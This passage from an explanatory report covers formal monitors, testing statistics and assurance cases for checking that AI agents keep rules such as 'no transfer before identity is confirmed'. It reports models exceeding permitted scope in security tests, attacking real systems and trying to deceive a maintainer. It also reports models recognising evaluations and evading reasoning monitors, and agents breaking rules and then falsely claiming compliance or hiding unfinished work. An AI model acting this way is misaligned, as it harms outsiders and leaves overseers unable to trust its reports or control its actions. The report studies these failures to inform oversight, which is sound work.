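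C2 as written has a related weakness, since a confirmation at the start of a session still counts many hours later. The logic that Kekatos and colleagues use can set a time limit. They tested a 24-hour limit on a log they wrote themselves, because none of the three attack collections they examined records the time of an action. Consent given 12 hours earlier satisfied the rule, but consent given 48 hours earlier did not. They propose that every log entry should have twelve fields, including the time, the recipient and an identifier for any approval.

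More fields help only if the entries are true. When Kekatos and colleagues planted misleading entries, the payee rule accepted nearly all of the payments it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by restricting the rule to answers from lookups the agent had actually made. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped, because it only reveals changes made after an entry is stored.

### From a written policy to formulas

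An engineer can write the formula for C2 by hand in a few minutes. A firm's full policy may contain dozens of such rules, so developers increasingly have language models translate them into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls this translation the bottleneck of the approach. It cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote well-formed output 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

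These figures are weak evidence about rules like C2, because the benchmark task is to describe planning problems and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Dantas and colleagues rate the finding "very low", the lowest rating on GRADE, a scale from medicine for how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. This rating means that further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. Seven of their nine main claims are rated "very low", and the other two are rated "moderate".

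Results also vary with the kind of translation. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on a language for describing entire systems, and at most 8.6% of the specifications were correct. *LTLGuard* (2026) had small models translate requirements into temporal logic, with symbolic checks to catch mistakes, and the best result was 78.6%. Temporal-logic rules seem to be much easier to translate than whole systems. But if one formula in five was wrong, a firm would still have to read them all before using them.

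An error in translation can be hard to spot. Suppose a model uses checked(c), which is true whenever an identity check takes place, instead of confirmed(c) when it translates C2. A failed check would then unlock the account, and the monitor would report no violations because it enforces the formula as written.

Developers have several ways of looking for such errors:

- **Test traces.** In MENTOR, one model writes the formulas while another invents traces and labels each as allowed or forbidden. A program finds the disagreements, and the models revise their work until none are left or they reach a limit. Anand and colleagues say that this gives some evidence that the formulas match the manual but doesn't prove it.
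- **Translating back.** *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a model describe each rule in words without seeing the original sentence, and then compares the two. It also compares the rules' decisions with those of a language model that reads the written policy, but agreement there could mean that both models misread it in the same way.
- **Templates.** In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model only fills in a form, and a fixed program builds the policy from it. This rules out some errors, but the program will also compile a form with a wrong entry.

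Automatic tests may miss most mistakes. The developers of the template method had previously built a system with five such tests, which caught 9.2% of the errors they planted in correct policies. For now, somebody who knows the policy probably has to read the formulas, which can be manageable. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft formulas for three sets of tasks, then compared the formulas with the policies clause by clause. This took a few hours per set, for 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

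### Checking the plan, then each call

Once the firm has its formulas, it can check an agent's plan before the agent acts. In Soteria, the agent writes its plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions, and a program verifier checks whether every path through the flowchart satisfies the formulas. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan to cancel an airline booking looks up the booking, checks that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The airline's policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The plan can reach the cancellation without that check, so the verifier rejects it and the agent has to repair it. The verifier would also reject a plan for the adviser if any path led to a transfer without the identity check.

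An agent's actions need checking even when its plan is good, because it may not follow the plan. When He and colleagues added plan verification to an agent on 50 airline tasks, violations fell only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. They reached zero only when a monitor also checked each call.

Some monitors use another language model to judge whether a call is allowed. The model can interpret messy text and apply the policy as written, but its answers can be wrong or inconsistent. Other monitors use ordinary code or a logic solver. *VIGIL* (2026), for example, checks each decision with a single solver query, which also identifies the call that broke the rule. These checks give the same answer every time, and Xiao and colleagues found them orders of magnitude faster than a model judge. They work only for rules that can be tested against recorded facts,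 so they can enforce "identity confirmed" but not "the client understood the risk".

Anand and colleagues found that an agent told only "no" may keep attempting blocked calls and never finish the client's task. MENTOR therefore tells the agent which step is missing or suggests arguments that the rules allow. Agent-C, one of the systems in the review by Dantas and colleagues, intervenes earlier, steering the model to a permitted call while it is still writing. With Agent-C, the share of GPT-5's runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

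Repairing a call is riskier than refusing it in one respect, because the repaired call may satisfy every rule and still not do what the client asked. If the monitor reduces a transfer from €5,000 to a permitted €3,000, the client may miss a house payment without knowing why.

ProbGuard, another system in the review, uses earlier runs to estimate how likely a violation is in the next few steps, and intervenes before it happens. It reduced unsafe behaviour in household agents by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. Predicting violations this way is useful when nobody can say exactly which action is dangerous. But for C2, a monitor that let through a third of the early transfers would be much worse than the three-state machine.

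### The verifier tax

A firm could block every forbidden call and still have a useless adviser. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most important finding in their review. In one study, up to 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they looked for other unsafe ways to finish.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. Each model was tested in three arrangements: acting directly, with a general verifier, and with a verifier that had the policy in its instructions. Each combination of task, model and arrangement ran three times, for 2,970 runs in total. The verifier was the same language model as the agent,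 with a different prompt. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the last one went ahead anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
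| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

These numbers don't support the review's summary that enforcement reduces safe success. Without a verifier, the agents completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks safely, so the rate had little room to fall, and it did not fall in any of the four settings. Sah and colleagues did find that adding a verifier increased computation, with 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens used.

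The 94% is also hard to interpret. It is meant to be the share of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals on the retail tasks that the verifier stopped. But when Sah and colleagues audited the same model's retail runs with a script, they found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of them. Both figures can be right only if the verifier missed most violations of this kind and the 94% leaves them out. They do say that a verifier which only reads text struggles to tell whether an identifier came from the records or the model made it up. In one run, the agent made up a customer's details and the test environment accepted them, much as the adviser's log accepted Ben's passport for Ana.

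### Two studies in which blocking helped

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking some of an agent's actions can increase the number of tasks it completes. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench and wrote four short programs that compare a proposed change with the database. One blocks the cancellation of any booking that the policy makes non-refundable. With these checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

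They attribute this to the airline's software, which carries out any well-formed request, including ones that the policy forbids. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. Cancelling the wrong booking fails the task, but if a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still succeed. The gains were concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check blocked an action. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

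The four checks varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were right, and that check produced nearly all of the improvement. Only 2 of the baggage check's 42 refusals were right. An exact program can enforce a misunderstanding of the policy, so a firm also has to count how often its monitor blocks actions it should have allowed.

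He and colleagues report stronger results for Soteria. They tested it with four models on 207 tasks, made up of the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and a set of longer jobs with files and documents. They recorded no violations, and Soteria completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best competing method. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best competing method.

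He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score zero. The absence of violations shows that the monitor works, but it can't reveal rules that the formulas leave out or get wrong. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, so part of the specification was fitted to these tasks.

The gain in completed tasks is better evidence, because the benchmark's measure of completion does not depend on the formulas, but the gain is not uniform. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts at a plan instead of the main test's eight, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and a simpler rule-based monitor, AgentSpec, completed 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error. On the file and document jobs, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6%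 of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% with no checks, although more than half of the tasks completed without checks involved a violation. Soteria also cost about two and a half times as much as the unchecked agent on the airline tasks with that model, because it writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation.

### Why the results disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is the models they tested. Sah and colleagues used models with 9 and 20 billion parameters that almost never completed a task safely, even when nothing blocked their actions. On He and colleagues' airline tasks, unchecked models completed at least 28% without a violation. A verifier can reject an agent's mistakes, but that won't make an incapable agent able to do the task. The studies also define violations differently. Sah and colleagues count any identifier without a source in the records, which may be stricter.

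The kind of verifier seems to matter too, and here there is a comparison with the models and tasks held fixed. He and colleagues also ran a model judge called NeMo Guardrails, which, like the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study, used the same language model as the agent. These are the violations they counted across the 50 airline tasks:

| Type of check | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
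|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 25 | 28 | 11 |
| Model judge (NeMo Guardrails) | 23 | 25 | 23 | 11 |
| Rules in code (AgentSpec) | 8 | 14 | 21 | 7 |
| Soteria | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge made no difference for two of the four models and little for the other two. AgentSpec did better with all four, although its rule format probably couldn't express everything in the formulas.

Fewer violations did not always mean more completed tasks. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec raised the share completed without a violation for three of the four models. On the retail tasks, it lowered that share for all four, including from 46.5% to 37.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Reddy and colleagues saw a similar split. With their checks for eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, and they attribute it largely to a bug in one check. They point out that the retail software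 already rejects many forbidden requests, so an extra monitor has few silent errors to prevent and can still block legitimate requests.

Soteria improved the retail results for all four models, which suggests that the plan helps in a way that blocking doesn't. Without checks, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human, but it made the change when a plan named the next step. Guidance can't fully explain the results, though, because Reddy and colleagues gave their agents only a reason for each refusal and still saw a large gain, while the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study also gave reasons and helped very little.

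Nobody has yet run a code-based monitor on Sah and colleagues' two small models, or their verifier on a strong model, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the checks. The choice of check is easier for C2. A few lines of code can determine whether the trace contains a confirmation for this client, so the firm has no reason to use a language model.

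## Developers' tests and the safety arguments built on them

Neither a proof nor a monitor covers a conversation in which the chatbot talks a cautious client into buying a risky fund somewhere else. But before launch, the firm can run many conversations between the chatbot and invented cautious clients and count how often the chatbot breaks the rule.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the firm runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no violations. If the adviser breaks the rule in a fraction p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, that is about 5%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce no violations in less than 5% of such tests. If a test of n conversations finds no violations, the limit is roughly 3/n.

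If clients have a million conversations a day, a rate just under 0.1% still means about 1,000 violations a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the firm would need about three million trials without a violation.

The trials also have to be independent. If the firm ran each of 100 scripts 30 times, and the adviser nearly always does the same thing with the same script, the firm has closer to 100 independent trials than 3,000, and the limit is about 3%.

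The limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Suppose 1% of real clients have just lost money and beg for a way to win it back, and the adviser gives in to half of them. The true violation rate is 0.5%, or 5,000 violations a day. If the test included no clients like these, more testing of the same kind would never reveal the problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs another n hours without failing is about 50–50. The adviser would complete its next 3,000 conversations in a little over four minutes. The accepted rate of catastrophic failure for airliners is about one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years.

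### How developers test constraints

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also do adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or other models search for inputs that make the system misbehave. They publish many of the results in a system card, a report released with a new model.

The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and avoids a forbidden shortcut that testers planted in a hard problem. Other chapters cover jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules, and instructions hidden in material the model reads. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its staff's use of its coding agent. These simulations should resemble real work more closely than invented tasks do.

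When adversarial testing finds a violation, it shows that the system can break the rule, as a verifier's counterexample would. But if 10% of attacks succeed, it doesn't follow that 10% of ordinary conversations go wrong, because the attackers chose their inputs to cause trouble. And if no attack succeeds, someone with more time or a better idea may still find one that does.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The 0% is stronger evidence the more cases were tested. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

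### Deciding whether a trial broke the rule

Someone has to check the 3,000 transcripts for violations, and developers often give this job to another language model. If that model misses half of all violations and flags none, the developer can only conclude that the violation rate is below 0.2%.

Rules about the order of events are particularly hard for such judges. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) therefore use a language model, the labeller, only to mark which basic facts are true at each step, such as "money left Ana's account" or "the adviser confirmed Ana's identity". An ordinary program then applies the temporal-logic formula to the labels. The auditor needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so the method works on a model whose weights and code are secret.

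The program uses a technique called progression. After each step, it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. C2 starts as "no transfer until identity is confirmed", and three things can happen at a step:

- The adviser looks up a balance. Neither fact is true, so the formula stays the same and the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet".
- The adviser confirms the client's identity. The formula becomes "true", and nothing later in the session can break it.
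- Money leaves the account first. The formula becomes "false", and the program reports a violation together with the steps that led to it.

For C2, progression gives the same answers as the three-state machine that monitors live transfers. But unlike the machine, it keeps each rule readable throughout, so an auditor can see which rule failed and can add one without rebuilding the rest. A rule with no deadline, such as one requiring that withdrawals eventually be paid, never gets the verdict "violated".

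Alamdari and colleagues prove that the method is sound if the labeller marks every relevant fact and never marks a false one. No language model is that accurate, but labelling a single step is much easier than judging a whole log. Their paper compares the two approaches on logs from three simulated settings, in which agents delivered packages, cooked meals and did school science experiments. Small models that only labelled steps matched or beat much larger models that judged the whole log. Giving the models that judged whole logs correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble tracking the order of events rather than identifying the events.

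An experiment with artificial logs had similar results. Smaller models began to fail on the rule "A happens, and later B happens" when about ten steps separated A and B. The strongest models handled this rule well at gaps of up to 1,000 steps but lost accuracy on a more complicated rule.

The first comparison favours the method somewhat. Alamdari and colleagues took their correct answers from the same program running on perfect labels, while the judges read the rules in ordinary language, so a judge that followed a rule's wording lost points if the formula differed from it. The method also needs facts that a labeller can recognise. "The adviser confirmed Ana's identity" is a reasonable candidate, but "the adviser talked Ana into it" is close to the question the test was meant to answer.

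### Two incidents that testing did not predict

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it.

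The model had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with the evidence edited. Near the point where the model committed to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real made the model more likely to write that it might be, from about 11% of replays to 88%. The share of replays in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

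Pre-release testing had given no clear warning of this. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5 and included exercises about respecting limits in the training of only one. Some of these were impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The only sign of a problem was that the version without these exercises did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, a difference within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version more usable, so the company released it.

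Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later test aimed at this kind of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, a copy of the model trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The earlier tests were too noisy, or too far from the situation that mattered, to distinguish the two versions, and a difference within a test's noise is weak evidence that two systems are equally safe.

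Another set of replays is relevant to how a firm should test C2. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. The model was already well into a forbidden course of action, so these numbers won't apply to an investment adviser. But if the firm's test conversations last five minutes and a real client talks for an hour, the rule will be much closer to the transfer in the tests than in real use.

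The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model tried to deceive the maintainer of an unrelated software project into accepting malicious code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

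Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that run for AISI, with another program simulating the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so the model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 included, the model continued attacking in every replay.

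They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Still, the explicit prohibition had a large effect, while the facts that should have implied it had no effect. A firm that tests its adviser with the instruction "never transfer money before confirming identity" learns something about how the model follows that instruction, but very little about whether it will keep to limits it is expected to infer from the situation.

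Developers do not normally release models without safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A test without safeguards can therefore overstate how often customers would see such behaviour, though it is more informative about what happens when the safeguards fail.

### Three tests of nearly the same constraint

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each built new tests after incidents of this kind. All three tests give the model a hard or impossible cybersecurity exercise and measure whether it stays within the permitted limits:

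| Model | OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | – | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 33% | 0.3% |

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The AISI figures cover only the last of five stages of an attack, while Anthropic used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. These differences may be enough to explain why Opus 5 scores 31% on one test and 1% on the other.

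AISI's narrower definition doesn't explain the results for GPT-6 Astra. It should have lowered the model's rate, but the rate was 0% in OpenAI's test and 32% in AISI's. A customer would think GPT-6 Astra much the safer of the two OpenAI models after seeing only OpenAI's test, and the opposite after seeing only AISI's.

### Models that recognise tests

GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently in AISI's test because it did not believe the test was real. In 89% of its runs, Järviniemi and colleagues found reasoning that correctly described the tool responses as fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. A model that concludes nobody can get hurt may do things it would not do to real people, in which case the 32% figure is too high for real use. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were outside the model's instructions even in a simulation. The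 Mythos 5 incidents are another reason not to dismiss such results, because that model called real targets simulated and attacked them.

A model may also look better than it is because it behaves well when it suspects its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer Claude models raised it far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence how much of the fall from 60% to nearly zero reflects better behaviour and how much better recognition of tests.

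Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and found so much awareness of evaluation that it did not consider low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence either way, the news site Transformer reported. The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

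This undermines the arithmetic for the adviser. If the model can tell invented clients from real ones, 3,000 clean trials put a limit only on how often it breaks the rule with clients who look invented. Running 30,000 more would tighten that limit but wouldn't measure how the model treats real clients. More realistic tests would help, and the firm could build them from past clients' conversations, with their consent. But most of the evidence about what a model has recognised comes from its written reasoning, so these figures would not count a model that recognises a test without writing that down.

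### A good safety record and a broken rule

Measuring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has an unusually large record of real use. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The article also reports that California decided on 11 November 2026 to bar the cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

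Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these events add nothing to a count of injury crashes. Measuring how well the cars keep out of closed roads would require counting the closures they came to and how many of those they entered. If closures were rare or usually empty, the cars could enter every one and still have an excellent crash record.

Even for crashes, 270 million miles is not enough to answer every question. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on US roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without a fatal crash, we could be 95% confident that its rate was below about 11 per billion. That would barely show that the fleet was no worse than human drivers. Injuries are far more common, so the same mileage gives much stronger evidence about them.

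Good outcomes are even weaker evidence that an adviser follows C2. Suppose one transfer request in 10,000 comes from a thief. An adviser that never checked identities would still send 99.99% of transfers for the right person, and the firm might go months without a complaint.

### An assurance case for C2

Aircraft makers show that a catastrophic failure is a one-in-a-billion event by explaining why the aircraft should be safe and using tests to look for mistakes in the explanation. Engineers set out such an explanation as an assurance case, which is called a safety case when the property is safety. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into claims, evidence and an argument. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects them in steps, each of which supports a larger claim with smaller claims or with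 evidence, up to a single claim at the top.

For C2, the top claim could be "In the live service, no money leaves a client's account before the adviser has confirmed that client's identity." The firm has to support it with several smaller claims and look for reasons why each might be false, which specialists call defeaters.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The formula says what C2 means | Compliance staff read it and checked example traces | A check at nine in the morning still counts at midnight |
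| The monitor blocks every transfer that the formula forbids | A proof about the monitor's code | The proof covers an older version |
| Every transfer goes through the monitor | Only the monitor holds the password for the payment system | Staff can make transfers from another program |
| A logged confirmation is true | 3,000 attempts with forged documents, none accepted | A genuine passport counts for the wrong account |
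| Nothing else in the software moves money | A review of the code libraries that the firm installed | A payments library retries failed transfers by itself |

The fourth row is where Ben got through with his own passport. All 3,000 trials used forged documents, so more trials like these would not have found the bug that credited his confirmation to Ana. But someone who asked how the claim could be false might have thought of a real document from the wrong person. The firm would then change the software to compare the name on the passport with the name on the account, and add trials in which impostors send their own genuine documents.

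There is no clear point at which to stop searching for defeaters, the objections that could undermine a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be strong enough that no further information would overturn it, and they want critics to argue against it. But they warn that identifying hazards is an inexact science, and that engineers often get the assumptions about a system's surroundings wrong. If only its supporters have examined a case, it may list only the objections they knew how to answer.

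With a good case, developers can conclude more from the same tests. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who, before testing starts, are 95% confident that a system contains no relevant fault. After n hours without a failure, they can expect about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, they would have only a 50–50 chance of another n. On that reasoning, 3,000 trials of the C2 software without a failure could justify opening it to 30,000 real requests. If those also produced no failures, the firm could expand about tenfold again, a process Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping.

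The prior confidence has to come from understanding how the system works. Engineers can understand the monitor for C2 because it is a few lines of ordinary code. Bloomfield and Rushby think machine learning cannot be understood this well, and they prefer to place a simple, well-understood guard around the learned component and assume as little as possible about the component itself. They accept that this is difficult when the guard also needs machine learning, as it does in a self-driving car to recognise other vehicles.

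The chatbot that talks a client into buying a risky fund elsewhere presents the same difficulty. Only another language model could interpret the conversation well enough to flag the problem, and engineers don't understand that model any better than the first. An assurance case for this constraint would have to rest mostly on the 3,000 test conversations and on the claim that the chatbot behaves with real clients as it did with the invented ones.

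## The system's own reports of whether it complied

The firm could also ask the chatbot whether it kept to its rules. After a session, the chatbot might write to Ana, "I confirmed your identity and then transferred €5,000." This message is easy to produce and understand, and it is probably the only evidence about C2 that Ana will see. But it comes from the same model that handled the money, and the model can write it whether or not it checked her identity.

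Asking a model in advance how it will behave tells the firm very little. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how language models said they would behave with how they behaved. Answers to direct questions had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour, where 1 would mean they tracked it perfectly. On two of the tests, including one on telling users what they want to hear, the models denied the behaviour almost every time. Answers to questions about AI assistants in general correlated somewhat better, at 0.16, so the little information in the answers seems to be about AI assistants as a group rather than the model itself.

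After a task, an accurate report should be much easier, because the model can usually still read the record of what it did.

### Reports after a broken rule

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights on simulated office work. In each of 97 scenarios, a rule prevents the agent from finishing the job. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and everyone else who could sign is away. The agent can stop and report the problem or break the rule. A program determines which it did from the tools' logs and ignores what the agent writes.

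Sometimes the user stated the rule, and sometimes it appeared only in an internal document. In half of these runs, the software also told the agent not to stop early and sent it back to work up to six times if it did. Under that pressure, the models broke 43.6% of the rules in documents and 8.5% of the same rules when the user stated them. They had rarely missed the rule, since in 98.3% of the document violations its text had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool.

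A language model then sorted the agents' final reports on 178 violations, all from tasks where the agent had kept the rule without the pressure. These are the results for seven of the models and for all 12 together:

| Model | Reports | Claimed compliance | Described the action, but not as a violation | Disclosed the violation | Left it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
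| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 20 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All 12 models | 178 | 60 | 49 | 67 | 2 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. A model that falsely claimed compliance after 26% of its violations would have about a 5% chance of making no false claims in ten reports. With only five reports, a model that did so after 45% of its violations would have about the same chance. The samples are small because these models seldom broke the rules. Models that broke them more often tended to disclose it less.

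The reports that described the action without calling it a violation can mislead a reader just as badly. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a second signature. It tried to sign in someone else's name, and the tool refused. It then released the money through an exception that, as it had noted in its reasoning, was only for payments returned by a bank. Its final report read, "I proceeded with the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation." Someone who had not read the documentation would take this to mean that the payment was allowed.

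*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found little concealment. The study gave 12 models the role of a company's purchasing assistant and an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, who cost nearly twice as much as the others. The models recommended uncertified suppliers more than 6,000 times, and in 96% of those cases they mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning. The share of these recommendations that never mentioned it ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% by model.

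Mentioning a rule doesn't amount to admitting a violation, though, and in some of the prompts the assistant was told that the regulation was not mandatory. The assistant's choice of supplier was also visible in its recommendation, whereas Ana can't tell from her adviser's message whether an identity check came before the transfer.

### Reports of unfinished work

An instruction to read every file before approving a software release is also a constraint, because it requires one step before another. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow such instructions and report truthfully when they don't. Twelve models were given five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini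 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and nothing else prevented the agents from finishing. The prompt asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

Smyth and colleagues leniently counted a file as read if a single line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Agents still left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

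| Model (100 runs each) | Read something from every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 looks the most honest of the five if we count only explicit false claims. But in 54 runs its report left out the gap, and a client who isn't told about a gap will usually assume there isn't one.

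Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that read something from every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew that more checking was needed.

In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the job to copies of themselves. More runs then covered every file, but the reports did not become more honest. In the runs that still missed files, between 83% and 100% of each model's reports were misleading.

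These rates probably overstate the problem for simpler work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections of files large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and five jobs are a small sample of what agents do.

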